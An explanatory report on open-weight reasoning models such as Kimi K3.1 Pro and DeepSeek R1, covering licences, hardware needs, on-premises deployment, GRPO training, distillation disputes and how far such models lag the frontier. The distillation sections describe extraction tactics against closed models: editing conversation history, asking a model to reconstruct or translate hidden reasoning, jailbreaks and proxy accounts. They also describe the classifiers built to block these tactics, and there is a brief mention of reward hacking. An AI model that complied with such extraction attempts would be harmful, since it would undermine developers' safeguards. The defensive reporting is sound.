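# Open-Weight Reasoning Models at the Frontier and the Governance of On-Premises Deployment

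## What are open-weight reasoning models and on-premises deployment?

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, and whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. On-premises deployment means running a model on hardware the user controls, with no data going to the company that trained it. The two usually go together, since a company needs a model's files to install it on its own server. The best models remain available only through their makers' websites and programming interfaces (APIs). But in 2025 and 2026, downloadable models, most of them Chinese, came within months of the frontier, meaning the best performance of any publicly released model at a given date.

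Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example of an open-weight reasoning model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October 2026 that the model was available through the company's own apps and API, and promised that the weights would follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. The model comes close to the strongest hosted systems on several tests. Anyone with enough disk space can now have a copy, but running it is harder.

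### Weights and licences

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in it that are set during training. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's weights are stored as files. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lists Kimi K3 as 118 files totalling 1.56 terabytes (TB). Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Anyone who has a model's files can run it and can also change its behaviour with further training, which is called fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, so outsiders can use it only as a hosted model, on a company's servers.

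Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. Open-source software comes with the code anyone needs to rebuild the program, and the equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code. Gillin (2026) points out in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models don't necessarily come with either. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its platform, lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. So an operator can run and alter K3, but can't rebuild it or check what data it was trained on.

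Licence terms vary a lot. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes how Moonshot AI has tightened its own. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the permissive MIT licence plus a requirement that very large products display the model's name, and the K3 licence adds limits on resale. A business that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold absurdly low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models already passes it. Internal use is exempt from both the display and resale conditions. Moonshot supplies the model "as is", and the licence does not require operators to keep logs, report misuse or stop using the model if Moonshot asks.

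### What a reasoning model does differently

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer with the first token it produces. The working often runs to thousands of tokens, in which the model tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes tries another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

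While a reasoning model works through a problem, the same weights produce one token after another, as in any language model. The differences are the training, which made useful working more likely, and the amount of computation used for each question. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a model that always thinks before answering and has three effort settings, "low", "high" and "max", with "max" as the default.

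Generating this working takes time. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a widely used free program for running models on servers, reports 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second when a small helper model drafted several tokens at a time and the large model checked them in one pass. At those speeds, 50,000 tokens of working would take about seven minutes without the helper and a little over two with it, so a server that feels quick for ordinary chat can feel very slow for hard problems.

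K3 returns its reasoning separately from the answer, and in a longer conversation the user's software has to send all of the earlier reasoning back with each new message. Whoever keeps the logs of such a conversation therefore has the model's reasoning as well as its replies.

### Where a model can run

The four common arrangements differ in who can see the traffic and who can stop it. The developer trains the model, a host serves it to other people, and an operator runs it for its own use.

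| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, for one account or for everybody |
| A third-party cloud host | The host | The host, for its own customers only |
| The customer's own servers | The operator, if it keeps any | The operator |
| A machine cut off from the internet | The operator, on that machine | Only someone who can physically reach it |

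K3.1 Pro spent its first days entirely in the top row. Once a developer publishes the weights, other companies soon start hosting the model, which adds them to the second row. On the day the K3 weights came out, Willison found seven providers already selling access through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Modal, a cloud company, now sells access to both K3 and K3.1 Pro by the token. A customer banned by one host can open an account with another. Moonshot can refuse a large host the separate agreement, but it has no technical means of shutting off the host's copy of the model.

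As a halfway option, a company can rent bare machines from a cloud provider and install the weights itself. The company keeps the logs. The provider does not normally read what passes through the machines, but it can still close the account. People often call this private deployment, but it isn't strictly on-premises because the company doesn't own the hardware.

The operator downloads the model files to the customer's own server and starts a program such as vLLM, which accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. Software written for a hosted model often needs only a new address for its requests. After the download, the model can run without a connection to its developer. However, vLLM's start command for K3 includes a setting that lets Python code from Moonshot's repository run on the server. A careful operator would read that code first or block the server's outgoing connections.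 The download does not include deployment-time safeguards, meaning the logging, misuse filters and account bans that a host runs on its own machines.

Air-gapping a machine, or cutting it off from the internet, prevents outgoing connections. Someone carries in the weights and any later versions on a drive, and nobody outside needs to know that the model is there.

### Fitting 2.8 trillion parameters into memory

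K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion total parameters, but it uses only about 104 billion of them, under 4%, for any one token. These are called the active parameters. This design is known as mixture-of-experts. In K3, nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts handle every token.

The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, which is why such a large model can answer at a tolerable speed. It does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the other experts. To run at full speed, a server must keep all 896 experts in the fast memory attached to its accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, or GPUs, that do the calculations).

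The other way to save is quantization, storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly train in a 16-bit format, or two bytes per weight. Rounding to 4 bits cuts the size by three quarters but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Moonshot limited that loss by training K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that the model adapted to the rounding.

K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take 5.6 TB at two bytes each, or 1.4 TB at half a byte (4 bits) each. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory each have 1.536 TB in total, so in theory the 4-bit weights fit, with about 136 GB to spare.

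K3 has the same number of parameters, but in practice its published files total 1.56 TB, which is more than the eight cards hold. Part of the excess comes from the 4-bit format, which adds a shared scaling factor to every block of 32 weights and so uses 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 TB. Layers that Moonshot left at higher precision probably make up the rest. The server also needs memory for a running record of every open conversation, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens in each.

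vLLM accordingly gives 16 as the minimum number of NVIDIA B200s, which are cards of the 192 GB class. The whole model "can barely fit" in one server with eight of the newer B300s, which have 288 GB each. That is enough to get the model running, and serving a whole company takes more. Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for production use and has published no minimum.

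So not everyone who can download the model can run it. 问舟 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology site ITHome, makes the same point in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* and all but rules out running the model on a single consumer graphics card. Hobbyists can run oversized models by rounding the weights more coarsely or leaving most of them in slower memory, but the results are worse or much slower. For everyone else, the barriers are money and engineering skill. A university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could rent 16 B200s.

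### What fits on one graphics card

Much smaller models run on hardware people have at home. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB. GMI Cloud, another hosting company, gives the example of Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with 4 billion active parameters that needs about 14 GB.

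In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090, a graphics card then priced under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, about level with OpenAI's o1, which had scored 75% the previous December. The top hosted model had reached 87% by that July. Some small models perform well partly because they were distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model.

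Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The data are also more than a year old. Some engineers still expect the pattern to hold. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 will run a more efficient model that matches GLM-5.2, one of the large Chinese open-weight models of 2026. GLM-5.2 itself is too large to fit on the card.

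If that is roughly right, the hardware barrier to any given level of ability is temporary. K3.1 Pro's files will stay the same size, but a later model about as capable may need far less memory.

### Who runs models on premises, and why

Privacy is the most obvious reason to run a model on-premises. A hospital or bank that runs its own model doesn't have to send patient notes or client files to another company, which the law sometimes forbids. In Uptime Institute's *AI Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025), 46% of data centre operators named data sovereignty, meaning control over which country's laws apply to the data, when asked what decided where they ran AI models. Half said they already had the building and equipment.

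National control is the same concern applied to a state. A government that relies on a foreign company's API can lose access because of a decision made abroad. If it holds the weights, it keeps access to the model even when the developer is foreign. TechNode reports that Huawei supports K3.1 Pro on its own accelerators, so an operator in China does not have to depend on American chips either.

Model weights stored on an operator's own hardware stay the same until the operator replaces them. This stability matters to anyone who has to test a system before using it. The developer of a hosted model can update or retire it, and a bank that spent months validating one version may then have to start again.

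Cost is the weakest of the usual reasons for owning the hardware. Open-weight models are often much cheaper than the leading closed ones, but a customer can get most of that saving from a third-party host. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, the largest group of firms placed themselves in a usage band that tops out at 10 billion tokens a month. At Modal's prices for K3.1 Pro, about $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a firm using 10 billion would pay between $20,000 (all input) and $100,000 (all output) a month, before discounts for repeated text. A server with eight B300s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, plus electricity and staff. Owning can save money, but probably only for a firm that keeps its machines busy day and night.

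There is only patchy evidence on how common this is. In November and December 2025, Deloitte surveyed 515 decision-makers at US organisations with annual revenue above $500 million. Of these, 64% had begun building on-premises "AI factories" (dedicated computing, networking and storage for AI), and 88% expected to have them by 2028. But these organisations used closed models more than any other type, so the 64% figure can't be used as an estimate of the share running open-weight models.

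Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), which covers all company computing and not only AI, found that third-party facilities hosted more workloads than companies' own data centres for the first time. Techstrong IT reports that 46% of workloads were in third-party facilities, 44% in company data centres and 10% in server rooms and cabinets. According to Dubie, the survey had more than 1,600 participants, and security and regulation continue to keep many workloads on premises.

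Use of open-weight models has risen sharply. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, a company whose gateway routes requests to many AI models, showing that the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. However, gateway traffic mostly goes to hosts, and a model on a private server may not appear in any traffic figures. No one knows how many organisations run a frontier-class open-weight model on their own machines, but they are probably a small fraction of those using one through a host, because the hardware is expensive.

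## How did open-weight models catch up on reasoning?

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, had no open-weight rival when it came out in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025, and several other labs produced reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵.

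DeepSeek has moved on to V4, and R1 is now mainly of historical interest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that the company described it as competitive with Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. K3.1 Pro followed in October.

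R1 is still the easiest place to see how the training works, because DeepSeek published the method in detail.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, then made R1 by a longer process that built on R1-Zero. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained only to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

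In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For R1-Zero, each step went like this:

1. The training program took 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, all with answers that a computer could check.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, reasoning first. It picked its tokens partly at random, so the 16 attempts differed.
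3. Fixed rules scored every attempt. A mathematics answer earned the reward if the final result matched the known one, and a program earned it by passing a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that kept the reasoning between the required markers.
4. The training program compared each score with the other scores for the same question.
5. It changed the weights slightly, so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts became more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable.

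DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. It did not grade the reasoning itself, so an attempt that digressed, backtracked or used an unusual method could still earn full marks if the result was right.

Developers often train a second neural network to judge a chat model's answers. DeepSeek instead judged the attempts with a rule that compares two numbers, because such a rule is much less vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds bad answers that still score highly.

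### The group-relative advantage

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt a number, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. Leaving the format reward aside, right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model towards each right answer more strongly than it pushes it away from each wrong one.

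If only one of the eight answers were right, it would get about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal. The method therefore needs questions the model already solves some of the time, which requires a fairly strong base model. Guo and colleagues credit the large amount of mathematics and code in V3-Base's training text with enabling it to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

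PPO, the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from an extra model that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. This extra model is usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. It also limits how far one update can shift the probability of an answer and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

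### What the training changed

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score.

The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no rule rewarded length. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often, as it broke off to recheck a step. Accuracy jumped again at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

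R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. Next, it had the model write many answers, kept the best, and fine-tuned on them together with ordinary writing tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, puts this combined set at about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

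The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, barely above R1-Zero. Training on the readable examples had first cut the score to 59.0%, and the next round of reinforcement learning brought it back up to 74.0%. So most of the mathematical ability came from trial and error, and the other stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. On a test of following instructions, R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

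The method did not suit tasks such as essay writing, which no simple rule can score. It was also hard to apply to software engineering, because each attempt took so long to test, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it. R1 was not much better than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 at those tasks, which may partly explain why so few people used it for practical work.

### Sparse models and published recipes

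The mixture-of-experts design that makes K3 cheaper to run also makes such models cheaper to train. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Using every parameter for each token would have taken 18 times as many operations. The real saving is smaller, because a model that did so would probably have been better. The design also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, since the model has to write millions of long answers during that stage.

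Sparse design only partly explains K3's performance. Moonshot's model has 104 billion active parameters, almost three times as many as V3, so it also uses much more computation on each token.

DeepSeek published its training recipe along with R1. The paper lists the reward rules, group size and learning rate, and the base model was already available to download. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an AI Proem newsletter article, reports an explanation its author heard from others, that DeepSeek supplies a nearly frontier-level base model and everyone else closes the remaining gap with post-training (all the training after the base model).

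Epoch AI doubts that copying gives the smaller labs much of an advantage. The richest labs read the same papers, and they can copy an open model more easily than anyone can copy theirs. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the rival would keep improving its models in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests they cannot simply look up what works.

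Published recipes probably explain why so many labs had reasoning models so soon. DeepSeek's R1 also changed what companies were willing to release. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Open-weight models therefore caught up partly because capable labs decided to publish their weights.

### More reinforcement learning on the same base

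K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent case of progress through post-training. Moonshot AI describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", most of it apparently used for reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. R1's training had relied on short problems with a single checkable result, whereas K3.1 Pro's tasks include long coding jobs, which require a sandbox, an isolated machine where the model can run programs and see the results. Moonshot says it had to rework its sandboxes, scheduling and task quality checks before extra computation reliably improved results.

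On Moonshot's internal test of long coding jobs, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. Moonshot wrote and ran the test, so the exact gain should be treated with some caution. But the two models share a base, so the improvement must come from post-training. Other companies' models could still have contributed, because post-training is also when a developer would use their outputs.

### How distillation works

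Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. A lab that uses a rival's model through an API normally sees only the text, so it sends many prompts, saves the replies and fine-tunes its own model to predict them token by token. People also call this distillation, and the current dispute is about this second method.

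The most valuable text is the teacher's reasoning, because it contains the method as well as the answer. Companies with closed models usually hide the raw reasoning and show a summary. Anthropic says DeepSeek got around this by asking the model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step.

A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek prompts that had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that its grades could serve as rewards. It also reports that labs use a stronger model to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Using a model as the grader gets around R1's main limit, because a good enough grader can score work that no simple rule can.

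Distillation is not improper in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and DeepSeek published small models that it had distilled from R1. The objections concern scale, concealment and breach of the teacher model's terms of service.

### The accusations and the Chinese replies

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the training text for DeepSeek's V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI models, but say these came from ordinary web pages and that DeepSeek did not add them deliberately.

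In February 2026, Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the traffic through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

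The White House made the same accusation on 23 April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

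The memo also argued that covertly distilled models match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and cited the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

In July, six days after K3 came out, Kratsios wrote in a post, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He alleged that the company had built an internal platform to do it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he also defended "legitimate" distillation as part of open innovation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems.

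On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any.

The timing argument somewhat weakens the claim about Fable. Fable 5 arrived in June, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes, and K3 launched on 16 July. Less than seven weeks is too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter base model on Fable's outputs, but it's probably long enough to use them in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, records one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The timing argument also doesn't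 address the charge that Moonshot had been collecting outputs from earlier Claude models for months.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broadest accusation of distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that DeepSeek had run campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They described a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that disguise where requests come from. They also said that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

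The agencies were guarded about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". An embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic announced in October that it had cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, explains how.

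First, Anthropic made hidden reasoning harder to reach. Attackers could previously take a conversation in which Claude had already reasoned, edit the earlier messages and repeatedly try to make the model recite that reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the history this way on the newest models. Second, Anthropic uses classifiers to detect and block extraction attempts, such as a request to translate the earlier reasoning into another language. It puts their false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Third, it tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts and charges them for blocked requests. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

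OpenAI followed in November with similar measures. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. He objects that customers pay for those tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Those customers therefore have a practical reason to prefer K3, which doesn't hide its reasoning.

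### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong, although outsiders can't inspect the underlying logs. The evidence on how much it improved the models is much weaker. The agencies, quoted by KEYT, called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how good the models would have been without them.

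Anthropic's experiment comes closer to a measurement. According to 许, Anthropic trained one student model on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test made of real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found that students did better when trained on exact reasoning than on summaries. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how a student would have done with no help from Claude, which is the baseline needed to measure how much Claude helped overall. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the answer.

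Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computation distillation saves. Its starting point was that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch looked first at DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from Alibaba. The distilled models matched models trained with much more computation, but the saving varied from several-fold on graduate-level science questions to more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. A difference that large suggests that the gains were partly specific to the kind of problem.

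Broader comparisons gave smaller figures. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other parts of its training also helped, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect. Smaller students also perform worse. On the AIME, R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, while its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%.

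Epoch concludes that distillation probably narrows the computation gap severalfold but doesn't close a tenfold gap, though it calls this a weak guess from patchy data.

DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into its student models. If each exchange with Claude averaged 10,000 tokens, as Epoch assumes, MiniMax's traffic would total at least 100 billion tokens, Moonshot's about 34 billion and DeepSeek's only 1.5 billion. So Claude probably contributed a lot to MiniMax's models and rather little to DeepSeek's, at least through the traffic that Anthropic reported in February.

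Distillation is also unlikely to replace reinforcement learning. Epoch cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model generally needs its own large-scale trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks. Copied reasoning can give the model a better starting point, and a borrowed grader can supply some of the rewards, but the lab still has to build the sandboxes and pay for the computation. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% involved no worked solutions from other models, except any already in the web text.

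Epoch published its estimate in April, three months before K3, and judged that labs with a tenth of the computation probably couldn't compete fully at the frontier. K3 came closer than that judgment suggests, possibly because Moonshot had more computation than outsiders assumed. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If that is true, some of the progress that looks like the result of copying came from additional computing power.

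The new defences may provide a better test. If distillation is the core of these companies' progress, the lag should grow once they can no longer collect new reasoning to train on. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios argued similarly in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as detection improved. K3.1 Pro can't settle the matter, because it came out in the same month as Anthropic's announcement and Moonshot must have done much of the training earlier. Even the next generation will be an imperfect test, since labs can keep using the data they have already collected or turn to models with weaker defences.

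## How close to the frontier are they now?

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios declared America's lead in advanced AI over, citing front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena in which K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Moonshot AI conceded in its launch post that K3 still trailed both models overall. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 12 on which K3 beat Fable 5, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 on which it beat the older Claude Opus 4.8.

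Moonshot's description was more accurate. Open-weight models have caught up with the frontier on several kinds of coding and office work. But across broad sets of tests, the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026, and the lag was often longer on tests with secret questions.

### Computing the lag

For any score s on a test, the lag is the difference between two dates:

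lag(s) = date an open-weight model first reached s − date a closed model first reached s

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On tests where R1 equalled o1-preview, the lag was therefore 130 days, or 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues found a lag of 8.5 months using their combined score for reasoning tests. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview on that measure, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025. The estimated lag therefore depends heavily on which tests are used and what counts as a match.

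The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent day on which the leading model of any kind had not been significantly better.

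Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to about 153.5 on 18 November. Going by these scores alone, the frontier had passed K2.6's level five months before K2.6 came out. But a company waiting for an open-weight model as good as GPT-5 had waited more than eight months. Epoch's method measures the lag from when GPT-5 lost the record, whereas the formula above measures it from when GPT-5 set the record. When closed models improve in large jumps, the two results can differ by months.

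ECI scores also have wide error margins. Epoch therefore refits the index on resampled data and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the refits. This is a generous rule, and requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to exceed the older model's raises the average lag from four months to six.

The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months, so six months seems to be the better estimate from Epoch's data.

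In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2023 at about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The gap varied a lot over that period and temporarily closed in mid-2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer four-month figure falls well inside the older interval, and Epoch changed its method in between, so the two estimates are only weak evidence that the lag has grown.

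The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests models for the government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

Another method is to set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measure how long open-weight models take to reach each one after a closed model has. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks done this way before K3 came out, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

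| Estimate | Open-weight models | What counts as catching up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best since January 2023 | An ECI score not significantly lower | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best from January to May 2026 | Beating the older model in at least 5% of refits | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A similar overall score on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
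| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A similar overall score on CAISI's tests | About 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | A higher combined score on four agent benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Count over 17 benchmarks | The first to reach each mark | Reaching the same mark | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |

CAISI and Cloutier's team used different benchmarks, and both found GLM-5.2 about six months behind GPT-5.2. Their agreement makes this one of the more reliable figures in the table. Cloutier's team also argues that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI, but that trend is based on only three eras, and the team chose where each one begins.

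### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap differs most between public and private tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own set, which includes non-public tests, it was eight months behind the frontier.

One of these tests is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. It asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, they scored 74% and 81%. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern, with 42% on PortBench and 75% on SWE-bench Verified.

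Developers can raise a public benchmark score without improving the model much. Test questions end up in training text, and a lab can build practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark. Closed labs can do this too, but Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably do it more aggressively.

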